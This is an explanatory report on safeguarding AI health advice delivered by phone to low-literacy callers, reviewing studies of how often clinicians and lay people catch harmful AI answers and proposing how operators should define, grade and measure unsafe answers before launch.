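# Safeguarding spoken AI health advice for people who cannot check it

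## The services, the callers and what checking an answer requires

Callers to an AI health advice service dial a number, ask a question aloud and hear an answer that a computer has composed for that call. They can use the cheapest handset and need neither internet access nor the ability to read. Organisations are now building such services in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where many women have had little schooling and many share a phone. The people who stand to gain most are also poorly placed to notice a wrong answer, so the task of catching errors falls first on the operator, the organisation that runs the service and decides what the assistant may say.

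Suppose a woman seven months pregnant borrows a neighbour's basic phone and asks about a headache and swollen feet. She hears that swelling is normal at this stage and that she should rest, raise her feet and drink water, and then she gives the phone back. Much of the time that advice would do no harm, since swollen feet and headaches are common in late pregnancy. But a severe headache with swelling, above all of the face and hands, can also mean pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy that can cause fits and kill both mother and child. Telling the two apart requires a blood pressure reading and usually a urine test. The safe advice is to go to a clinic the same day, but the advice to rest would sound just as good to her.

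Danger signs are symptoms that call for care at once. In a pregnant or newly delivered woman, the main ones are severe headache, heavy bleeding, fits, blurred vision, high fever, severe pain in the belly and difficulty breathing. Before the birth, they also include waters that break early and a baby who moves much less than usual. In a newborn, the signs are poor feeding, fits, fast breathing (sixty breaths a minute or more), a chest that draws in sharply with each breath, a body that is too hot or too cold, and little movement unless roused. Yellow skin on the first day of life is also a danger sign, as are yellow palms and soles at any age. Few callers will use these words, and a mother may even report a danger sign as good news, such as that her baby sleeps all day and hardly cries.

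### What checking would take

Verification here means that the caller establishes for herself, before she acts, whether the answer is right. The woman with the headache could do it with the help of any of these:

- knowledge to compare the answer with, for instance a memory that headache and swelling together are a warning
- a second source, such as a leaflet, the card from her antenatal clinic or a web search
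- the chance to read the answer again and see what it left out
- a sense of who is speaking, and so of how far to trust the advice
- someone to ask

A woman with low literacy has few other sources to check the answer against, because leaflets, clinic cards and search results are written. She also has less knowledge to compare it with, though she still has some, because women learn about pregnancy from their mothers, the radio and earlier births. Her basic phone has no internet, so she cannot use the videos and voice messages that might otherwise help a woman who cannot read.

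No caller can reread a spoken answer, not even an obstetrician. The caller can ring again if she still has the phone, but an assistant that composes its answers may word the next one differently, and she cannot compare the two side by side. Voice also removes many of the signs people use to judge a speaker, such as a face, uniform or letterhead, and a synthetic voice can keep the same even tone whether what it says is right or wrong.

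Whether a caller has someone to ask depends mostly on the household. Komal Vilas Thatkare, a 32-year-old mother in Mumbai who used a health chatbot, told a reporter for The Star's *How AI health care chatbots learn* (2024) that only men live in her home and that she has nobody there to ask about private matters. Voice also makes it somewhat harder to consult someone outside the home, because a woman can show a nurse a text message later but can pass on only what she remembers of a spoken answer.

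*Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), a case study for the mobile industry association GSMA, describes interviews with users of a voice assistant in Zambia. Some were more comfortable asking the assistant than asking their peers, because peers' answers may vary depending on who is asked. But most people find out that a source is wrong when another disagrees with it, and a caller with only one source never hears such disagreement.

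The nearest person with some health training is often a community health worker (CHW), a local who has trained for weeks or months to give basic care and advice. CHWs visit pregnant women and newborns at home, remind families of check-ups and vaccinations, look for danger signs and send people to a clinic. India has more than 1.03 million of them, called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). In *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (2026), a statement carried by the Consulate General of India, São Paulo, Indian officials credit ASHAs with following up with women who miss antenatal visits. Nigeria's community health extension workers do similar work after longer training.

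Families can seldom check a CHW's advice either, so health programmes give her a supervisor, usually a nurse or a more senior worker. The supervisor reviews her records, joins some visits to watch how she examines and advises, corrects her mistakes and helps with cases beyond her training. An AI assistant has no supervisor unless the operator appoints one.

### Who the callers are, and whose phone they use

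In India's latest *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (International Institute for Population Sciences, 2026), 73.7% of girls and women aged six and over had ever attended school; in rural areas, 69.2% had. Among rural women aged 15 to 49, 39.7% had ten or more years of schooling and 58.6% had ever used the internet, so a web search is not a realistic second source for the other two-fifths.

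School attendance is a poor measure of whether someone can read, though. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, enrolled 5,095 pregnant women in four districts of Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India. About 72% of them had completed secondary school or gone further, but only about 57% could read a sentence, so at least 15% had a secondary education and could not read one. An operator that estimates its callers' literacy from their schooling will overestimate it. The trial enrolled only women with access to a phone, so it left out some of the most isolated. Three-quarters of the husbands who answered the survey could read a sentence. The person in the house who can read is therefore often a man, which is little help to someone in Thatkare's position.

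Phone ownership has risen quickly but remains uneven. In the same national survey, 63.6% of Indian women had a mobile phone that they themselves used, with 77.6% in towns and 57.4% in the countryside, according to The News Minute's *Women’s internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain*. The gap between the sexes is wider in Pakistan, where 68% of women and 93% of men owned a phone in 2025, according to GSMA survey figures reported by Hussain (2026) in *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*. Of the Pakistani women who knew about mobile internet but did not use it, 57% gave trouble with reading and writing as a reason. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 383 million women across low- and middle-income countries own no phone.

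When people share a phone, a health line cannot identify the caller from the number. If the operator rings back to correct a mistake, a husband or a neighbour may pick up. The Zambian assistant that Deshpande describes uses data from each call to build a profile of the user in case they call again. If a pregnant woman shares a phone with her mother-in-law, the profile could combine their details, and the next answer could be based on the wrong information about age or pregnancy.

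### Three kinds of service

In prerecorded messaging, experts approve fixed audio or text messages once, and a computer sends them according to the stage of pregnancy or the child's age. India's Kilkari, for example, makes weekly calls voiced by a "Dr Anita". A mistake in a recording reaches everyone, but because it is the same each time, a reviewer can find it and correct it in one place. A message can also arrive in the wrong month if the programme has the wrong due date. The larger weakness is that recordings cover only the questions their makers foresaw, so the woman with the headache might hear accurate information about vaccination instead.

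At a staffed helpdesk such as PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, a nurse or trained agent answers questions. A nurse can ask how bad a headache is, sense that something is wrong and admit that she is unsure. She can also be tired, rushed or out of date, and two nurses may give different advice. Staff time is scarce, so when questions come in faster than staff can read them, an urgent one may wait behind a dozen about diet.

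Assistants that compose each answer afresh take almost any question without making callers queue. The operator can approve the documents and instructions an assistant uses and test it on thousands of sample questions, but nobody checks each answer before the caller hears it. An answer may be false, or true but wrong for that caller, and a tester who asks the same question the next day may not see the fault again. If the company that makes the underlying model changes it, answers across the whole service can change at once.

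Viamo, a social enterprise that runs free telephone hotlines with mobile networks, offers two of these kinds of service on the same line. Deshpande explains that in Zambia, government agencies approve its recordings before callers can hear them. The same menu leads to Ask Viamo Anything (AVA), an assistant that composes its own answers, and Viamo does not fully control their quality. Viamo filters out questions on certain sensitive subjects, but this would not protect the woman with the headache, because a harmless question like hers can still get a dangerous answer.

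### From spoken question to spoken answer

A call to such an assistant passes through what may be called the voice chain:

1. The caller asks her question and the telephone system records it.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
3. A language model composes a written answer.
4. Speech software reads the answer aloud, and the caller can ask something further.

On AVA in Zambia the wait between question and answer averaged three seconds.

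Each step works only with the output of the step before. If the software transcribes the woman's "headache" as "backache", the model receives a clear sentence about the wrong complaint and may give a sensible reply to it. In a text service she could check her own words on the screen, but on the phone she never sees the transcript, and if the reply does not name her complaint, she has no sign that anything went wrong.

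Speech recognition needs many hours of recorded speech to learn from, and most African languages have few. Imam, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*, counted 74 collections of recordings covering 111 of Africa's more than 1,000 languages. Much of the material is people reading aloud or speaking on the radio, which sounds very different from a worried woman calling on a poor line.

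Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that safety validation also cover whether the listener understood the answer and was able to act on it. The proposal is untested, but the point holds without a trial, because correct advice to go to hospital does not help a woman who took in only the part about rest.

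The language model in the middle is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text. It builds its answer a small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the operator's instructions, the caller's question and the words it has already produced. Because it generates its answer this way instead of looking up an approved one, it can respond to a question nobody foresaw, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that is false.

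Operators usually use retrieval to base the model's answers on trusted sources. The operator collects documents it trusts, such as the national guideline on pregnancy care, and software cuts them into short passages. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. Viamo's second product, Ask An Expert, similarly limits the material for its answers to content from partner organisations. Retrieval reduces the ways an answer can go wrong but does not remove them all. The search may bring up a passage on the wrong condition. Or the passage may say that swollen feet are normal unless there is also a headache, and the model may leave out the part about the headache. A literate person with a smartphone can often open the passage and compare, but a caller hears only the model's answer.

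Viamo began testing AVA in Zambia in May 2023 and opened it to all users of its hotline there in November 2024. By January 2025, about 36,000 people had asked it about 614,000 questions, and 23% of a sample of 730 questions concerned health. The service ran only in English, which about 2% of Zambians speak as a first language, and 78% of a small sample of users were under 25. These callers were not typical of the women described above, so their use of AVA is weak evidence about how an older woman who never went to school would use it.

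The service has since spread, with pilots in Botswana, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan. Ask An Expert runs with partners in India, Kenya, Niger, Pakistan, Sudan and Tanzania. Okeke (2025), in *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*, lists Urdu, Hindi and Swahili among the languages for the next markets. Okeke adds that callers learn they are speaking to an application and that Viamo reviews answers daily. This review happens after callers have heard the answers. Viamo and the health organisation Jhpiego are also building an AI hotline in Mozambique for people who care for orphans and vulnerable children living with HIV. The two plan an assistant for self-care and triage, the sorting of questions by how urgently a person needs care.

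Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale*, its current description of AVA, lists approved content, human review, referrals, call transfers and call-backs among what the platform can provide. Viamo says the right safeguards depend on the use, the country and the services available there. The assistant may therefore have a nurse behind it in one country but not in another, and callers cannot tell which from the voice that answers.

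## Deciding how much error-catching can be left to the listener

To set how accurate its assistant must be, an operator first has to decide how many wrong answers it expects callers to catch. Suppose a share *h* of all answers is harmful, and callers recognise and ignore a share *c* of those. Then *h* × (1 − *c*) of all answers are harmful and believed. An operator that assumes a high *c* can launch with a worse assistant, so it needs a good reason for the number it picks. The closest evidence comes from clinicians, health workers and members of the public who saw answers in writing, and all had advantages over the woman with the headache.

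### What trained people catch

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines records from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private social enterprise. From July to September 2024, clinicians there could press a button in a patient's electronic record to get comments on their notes from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who are not doctors but are allowed to diagnose and prescribe on their own. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for advice that could have harmed the patient and for signs that the clinician had followed it.

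The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and the reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4%. But they judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, with 37 a major concern and 78 a minor one. The clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48 (about four in ten). Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

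By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. Clinicians who could tell the two apart should have done the reverse. The way cases were counted may explain part of this. When the researchers audited the major concerns, many were judgement calls, and most were omissions, such as the model going along with a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept to her own plan could therefore count as having adopted harmful advice. This makes the 58% poor evidence that the model misled clinicians, but it does show how much bad advice trained readers failed to catch.

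The 7.8% is a poor guide to how a phone service would perform, because it comes from a 2024 model that commented on clinical notes without being given Kenyan guidelines. A newer model would probably do better, and a vague complaint over a bad line would probably make any model do worse. The four in ten is more useful, as a rough ceiling on what a caller might catch, because these clinicians had examined the patient and written down their own view first, knew that the tool could err, and could reread its advice. A caller may still fail to act on a wrong answer because the clinic is far away or her husband refuses, but these obstacles would also stop her acting on a right answer.

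The finding that no patients were injured applies least of all to a woman at home, who leaves no follow-up record to check. Clinicians followed the harmful advice in only 67 cases, so finding no injuries is compatible with a true injury rate as high as about one in 22.

Community health extension workers in Nigeria have less training than clinical officers, and they seem to filter advice even less well. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at two clinics in the city of Kano, where 21 of these workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. The worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor examined the same patient separately, gave the actual treatment, and then judged both versions of the worker's plan without being told which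 was which. The experiment's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as a September 2024 version of o1-mini.

The doctors found an error in 64% of the first plans and in almost the same share of the revised ones, although the workers had changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient on average. About half would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and about a third would have taken it further away. Based on the published averages, the workers accepted roughly 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, even though they had been told to treat the comments as possibly flawed and adopt only those they agreed with. Another language model sorted the recommendations, and a doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, but if the workers had been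 good at telling good advice from bad, these problems would not easily have hidden it. One worker, correctly advised to make sure a malaria test was positive before treating, deleted the test and kept the drug.

If no more than one call in a thousand may end with the caller believing a harmful answer, these results and the formula allow an assistant about 1.7 harmful answers per thousand calls if callers catch as many as the Kenyan clinicians did, and 1.0 if they catch none. Relying on callers therefore lets the operator relax the standard very little, even using the clinicians' rate, which overstates what callers would catch.

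### What the public catches

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used their normal methods, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than people without a chatbot, and they were worse at naming the condition.

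In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and people were bad at choosing between them. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, compared with 34% of those the models suggested. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, and neither could have known about the other's answer.

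A few participants did catch mistakes. Some redirected the conversation, and one seems to have held back a symptom to see whether the model's suggestion would fit it. Someone calling on a borrowed phone could in principle do the same, but it takes time, confidence and some idea of the right answer.

The study ran from August to October 2024, with chatbots far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may ask better questions, so the gap may well have narrowed. That lowers *h* but does not obviously raise *c*. It could even reduce *c*, because people get little practice in doubting an assistant that is nearly always right.

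An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that online participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and tended to say they would follow them. Participants correctly identified whether a doctor or a computer had written an answer about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Having time to read an answer does not guarantee that someone will catch a mistake either. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites the case of a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt.

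Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, report more hopeful results. They showed 15 chatbot answers to 115 adults, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. The researchers judged five of the answers to be wrong, and between 11% and 36% of participants thought each of these was accurate. Participants did best on an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn, and worst on one that put a headache with disturbed vision down to eye strain or dehydration and advised rest and water. The woman with the headache heard almost the same answer. The survey also asked participants directly whether the advice was accurate, which puts people more on their guard than a phone call would.

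### Wrong answers and little schooling

The closest study for people with less education is *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), which involved visits to 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, in north-western India. About four in five had no more than a high-school education, though they had worked as ASHAs for 15 years on average. Each looked at four mock chatbot exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. On routine matters with a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine, they said they would follow 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. When the official answer clashed with village life, such as when a family resists a hospital birth, they said they would follow 62% of the wrong answers.

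The women followed the chatbot's wrong answers much more often when it presented them as a fellow ASHA's story than as guidance from the health department. The percentages imply that they followed 34 of 36 wrong answers from the fellow ASHA and 2 of 25 from the department. Those numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. When the women compared the chatbots, they liked the fellow ASHA best by a wide margin and the health department least.

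The interviews suggest that an assistant should not sound official just because the official voice helped trained women. One woman said she already knew the right answer, and the official style made her slow down and compare. The voice worked because it made trained women check the advice against their training. A caller without training can't do that, and an official voice may simply make her obey. The finding about the friendly voice probably does carry over, since a person needs no training to be put at ease. Kilkari can use a reassuring "Dr Anita" because its recordings are approved, but an assistant that composes its own answers should not sound like a trusted friend.

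These women had years of experience in this work, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on training ASHAs with AI, describes earlier research in which ASHAs often assumed AI output was infallible. A first-time mother would probably not catch more errors than they did.

### The usual remedies

To help a voice-only caller, a safeguard has to give her something she can do soon after the call without a screen. It should also reduce her reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Most familiar safeguards fail to do one or the other.

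The disclaimer "This is a computer and it can make mistakes" is true of every answer, so it doesn't help the caller judge the one she has just heard. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better, comparing a standard one-line disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of AI among 500 online participants. The cards lowered people's trust by a moderate amount (0.45 of a standard deviation), and those written specifically about health lowered it further. But the cards didn't make people surer about when to rely on the AI, except for those who already knew more about AI. A general loss of trust could even hurt a caller, because it would also lower her trust in advice to go to hospital tonight. Operators should still tell callers that they are talking to a machine, because it is honest, but they should not count this as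 a safeguard.

In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 50% to 89% of people would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, depending on the answer, compared with 41% to 88% after an answer without one. The wording varied too much to isolate the disclaimer's effect, but nothing in these results suggests that disclaimers reliably lead more people to seek a second opinion.

Stated uncertainty does little more to help listeners catch errors. The same people mostly rated the chatbot as confident even when its answer was full of words like "probably". A synthetic voice is unlikely to make these hedges easier to notice. More fundamentally, hedges help only if they appear where the answer is likely to be wrong, and a false answer may contain none.

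Reading the source aloud ("according to the Ministry of Health") gives a caller a reason to believe the advice but no way to check it, because she cannot look the guidance up. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an online experiment with nutrition texts, found that participants frequently overlooked the source, and that it rarely changed their judgement when they did see it. Credentials also matter less to the people this report is about. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports that news of regulatory approval raised the chance of trusting an AI device by 25 percentage points among people who read health information well, and by 14 among those who read it poorly.

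Teaching callers to be critical is harder than it looks. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reviews field trials in South Asia. In one, an hour of face-to-face media-literacy training in the Indian state of Bihar had no effect. A months-long course for rural adolescents did work, as did WhatsApp corrections from an organisation that people trusted. The corrections are more encouraging for operators because they don't rely on the caller to find the error.

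Better evidence supports making people stop and think. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. Forcing them to pause before deciding reduced over-reliance on the AI, and so did giving them reasons against its answer when their trust was high. Reasons against the answer are more promising for listeners who lack relevant knowledge, because they supply some of it, while a pause alone is of little use.

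"Ask your health worker" at least gives the caller something to do, but its value depends on whether she can reach a worker that day and what she tells the worker. Judging by the Rajasthan figures, a worker who is asked whether the assistant's answer is right will often agree with it. If the caller describes the headache and swelling instead, the worker has to think the case through for herself. The assistant should therefore tell the caller which symptoms to report, rather than just telling her to confirm the advice.

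A condition that the caller can check on her own body is better still: "If you also have a bad headache or your sight is blurred, go to the clinic today, whatever else you have heard on this call." She can follow this advice without noticing that the answer was wrong. Denecke and Gabarron likewise recommend warnings tied to the symptom rather than generic ones. An operator could have experts approve such a line once, then record it and play it after every answer about pregnancy, so that the warning would not depend on the model generating it. However, none of these experiments tested this over the phone, and callers who hear the same warning every time may soon stop paying attention to it.

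Thumbs-up ratings, or their telephone equivalent ("press 1 if this helped"), come too early to register harm. High ratings can show an operator that the service is pleasant and easy to use, but they are not evidence that its answers are right. The health workers in Kano said the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits, while the doctors who saw the same patients found little or no improvement. The workers reported an error by the model in 0.5% of visits, but when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that it had made errors. They probably left errors unreported because each report required them to fill in an explanation, and a caller with little airtime has even less reason to report one. In Rajasthan, the women accepted mistakes most readily from the chatbot they liked best.

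### The case for relying on callers more

This may underestimate callers. They have information the model lacks, such as whether the clinic is open, which medicines it stocks and how much the baby usually feeds. Some of the poor advice in Kenya called for tests the clinics did not have, which a local would notice at once. One veteran ASHA in Rajasthan said she would catch a wrong instruction on these everyday matters even if a nurse gave it, and a grandmother who has raised six children might say the same. Women also discuss advice with relatives, who may remember a neighbour whose headache turned out to be serious.

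Listeners are best at catching wrong advice when it clashes with ordinary experience. Swollen feet and headaches seem normal, so listeners may not notice when an assistant wrongly dismisses them. A relative who agrees with the assistant makes the mistake harder to correct, and relatives can also overrule advice that is right.

A better argument is that many callers would otherwise get no advice or worse advice. In Kano, about four in ten of the health workers' unaided plans missed a diagnosis that needed treatment. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 36 doctors, nurses and extension workers in Lagos answered 15 questions on women's and newborns' health, first with their usual resources and then with GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time of the study in March 2024. Four clinicians, who did not know which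 answers were AI-aided, rated the aided ones higher on every measure, including safety. Extension workers gained the most, but they also reported disagreeing with the model less than the doctors and nurses did, so they were probably the least likely to notice its mistakes.

These results are a good reason to offer such a service, and even a caller who catches no errors might be better off with it. However, the results don't justify raising *c*. Whether the service is better than no advice also depends on what the caller would have done without it. A woman who reaches nobody may go to the clinic because she is worried, and a wrong answer that calms her would leave her worse off than no answer. Operators can find this out before launch by asking women like their callers where they would turn for each common complaint.

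In the meantime, it is sensible to assume that callers catch none of the errors that matter. An operator that wants to assume more should first test whether callers notice errors. It should play right and wrong answers to such women, ask what they would do, and correct every wrong answer before they leave. It should also count each kind of error separately. In the Kenyan review, the most common harmful outputs were unsuitable medicines (54 cases) and failures to mention a serious possible diagnosis (37), and a listener's chances of noticing these two errors are very different. The entries below are inferences from the evidence above, because none of these experiments used a phone line.

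| Type of error | Example | Caller | Relative or neighbour | Community health worker | Clinician reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | A newborn can go a whole day without feeding | Often, if she has had a child before | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Subtly wrong | A bad headache late in pregnancy just needs rest | Rarely | Rarely; may well agree with it | Sometimes, if she hears the symptoms and not only the answer | Usually |
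| Omitted warning | Swelling is normal, with nothing said about headache | Almost never, since nothing she hears is false | Only with experience of a similar case | Sometimes, if she asks about other symptoms | Usually, if the transcript has the question right |
| Wrong dose | Twice the right amount of medicine for a baby | Rarely, unless she has given it before | Rarely | Often for medicines she hands out herself, seldom for others | Yes, if the child's age or weight is recorded |

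## Setting the standard for a safe answer and grading against it

If callers catch none of the errors that matter, the operator has to find them itself before launch, and it can't count harmful answers until it has defined them. The work has a natural order:

1. Fix which questions the assistant may answer.
2. Choose the national guidelines it must follow, and settle the points on which they conflict.
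3. Define errors by how badly they could hurt the caller, counting what an answer leaves out as well as what it gets wrong.
4. Collect real questions from people like the callers.
5. Have local clinicians grade the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.
6. Measure how far the clinicians agree.
7. Only then bring in a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria.

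Starting with a model grader can cause problems, even though it costs little and can grade without fatigue. A team in India found this when it built MATRI, a maternal health assistant that answers written questions on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant and several rounds of work on how to grade it. MATRI's users can reread an answer, which callers cannot, but judging whether the words are safe is much the same task for written and spoken answers.

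MATRI's software first checks for signs that the user is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. It then uses fixed rules and a comparison with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms to identify urgent messages, and replies to them with text that experts wrote in advance. For other messages, it retrieves passages from vetted Indian guidelines, and a language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the tests) writes an answer from them. A final check can replace or add to that answer if it suggests an urgent problem.

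### What the assistant may answer, and by whose rules

MATRI is allowed to answer routine questions and tell people when to seek care, but not to diagnose, prescribe, name drug brands or help anyone learn the sex of a fetus. Firm limits like these make grading easier. For example, if the assistant isn't allowed to give doses, a grader can mark any dose as an error without checking whether it was correct.

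Refusing to answer can also be an error. The criteria MATRI's experts used include one category for refusing when a simple clarifying question would have been enough, and another for refusing without saying what to do next. A needless refusal is worse for a caller than for a WhatsApp user, who can at least try a web search.

The guidelines should be national, because countries differ in which medicines they stock and what a local clinic can do. Even official documents can disagree. The team behind ASHABot, a chatbot for India's ASHAs, found conflicting dosages in them. Retrieval makes such conflicts worse, since the software may find one document for one caller and the other for the next. Someone with authority, ideally the health ministry, should rule on each conflict, and the operator should then delete the rejected passage from the collection. Otherwise each grader will mark answers against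 whichever document she knows.

The ruling also has to define how soon "at once" is. Under MATRI's rules, a pregnant woman with heavy bleeding should go to emergency care, and one whose baby is moving less should go to a clinic the same day. If the standard only required telling both women to "seek care", an answer that let either of them wait until the weekend would pass.

### Grading by harm, with omissions counted

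An answer with no false statements can still lead to a death if it leaves out necessary advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test that uses real questions doctors had sent to specialists and counts missing advice as harm, just like bad advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four medical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Questions for specialists are harder than most callers' questions, so we can't infer much about a phone line from the 24.6% figure. Omissions probably do account for a large share of severe errors on a phone line, since most of the major concerns in the Kenyan clinics were omissions too.

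The NOHARM test also scores doing nothing. This would be useful for a phone service, because graders would have to consider whether the woman would have been better off not calling.

Severity scales already exist. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses the World Health Organization's classes of none, mild, moderate, severe and death, where severe harm includes major permanent injury and any harm that requires a life-saving intervention. MATRI's experts used four grades to rate the worst plausible harm if the user followed the answer exactly. The worst plausible harm is the right test for danger signs. Most headaches in late pregnancy are harmless, so a grader who considered only the likely outcome would excuse almost any missing warning.

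The classes below adapt these scales to a phone line. The examples and limits are suggestions.

| Class | Wrong advice | Missing advice | Limit at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: could cost a life or cause lasting injury | Tells a woman who has had a fit to rest at home | Does not say "go today" for a fever after birth | None in the test; one means fix and retest |
| Serious: could cause illness that needs treatment | Tells a mother to give water to a two-month-old in hot weather | Does not mention extra fluids for a child with diarrhoea | A small share, fixed before grading starts |
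| Minor: discomfort, expense or a wasted journey | Sends a woman to hospital for mild backache | Does not say to bring the antenatal card | Count them and watch the trend |

Finding no critical errors in a small test is weak evidence that they are rare. When graders find none in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Finding none in the answers to 781 questions, the number MATRI used, would rule out only rates above roughly one in 260. To show a rate below one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 answers with no critical errors.

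### Real questions and blind graders

MATRI's 781 questions are messages that users typed to an existing WhatsApp service whose scripted replies could not handle them. Many are short and vague, and some mix two languages in a sentence. People who make up questions for a test rarely write them this way.

A larger collection of spoken questions comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. They sent in 7,143 questions, and local nurses kept 5,609, including 802 on mothers and newborns.

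These questions are much more complete than those a phone line would receive. The team had trained the CHWs to give the patient's symptoms, age and history, and the nurses rejected any question without enough information for a sound reply. Many callers will ask something like "my head hurts, what should I take?", which the nurses would have had to reject. An operator should keep such questions in its test, because a safe assistant has to ask for the missing information.

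Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models answered the Rwandan questions. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 criteria, including omissions, the severity and likelihood of harm, and fit with local conditions. In English, the best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.56 and 4.53 out of 5. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The practitioners scored lowest, at 3.38, for including what was important, as one would expect of busy people writing short replies. They scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material.

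Some of that gap may reflect presentation. The researchers report that the graders seemed to favour long, structured answers, and the paper describes no step to hide which answers came from a model. A doctor can usually tell a model's orderly paragraphs from a colleague's two lines. Long answers are also a problem for a phone service because the caller has to remember what she hears. An operator should cut every answer to the length that callers will hear and remove headings and bullet points before grading.

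Even properly blinded graders can't take into account what the text leaves out, such as a patient's swollen face. In the Nigerian experiment, Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians grade written notes blind. These reviewers preferred the plans made with AI help, but the doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B produced nothing usable, and the other four models scored on average 0.15 points lower than in English, though still higher than the clinicians. The 0.15 is approximate because the graders saw different questions in the two languages. It also excludes the effect of speech recognition errors, because linguists corrected the Rwandan transcripts before they were given to the models. An average is a poor way to report safety, since a mean loss of 0.15 across a hundred answers could come from slight clumsiness in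 all of them or from five answers that each fall by three points. An operator should report the number of critical errors in each language separately.

### How far clinicians agree

In Rwanda, two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The team dropped 18 questions the doctors could not agree on. This makes the scores more consistent, but it hides how much the doctors disagreed at first, and the dropped questions may be the ones that most needed attention. An operator should keep the initial scores and measure the disagreement between them.

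The percentage of answers on which two graders agree is a misleading measure when most answers are good. Suppose each grader calls 90 answers in 100 safe, choosing at random. They will still agree on about 82 of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance level is the agreement expected if one grader's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two marks are. The quadratic version squares each gap, so on a scale from 1 to 3, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a two-point gap counts as 4.

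In MATRI, three maternal health experts graded 59 informational answers, 43 of which received grades from at least two experts. For medical correctness, the weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 and averaged 0.45, which means their disagreement was 55% of what chance would produce. For communication quality, the average was only 0.14.

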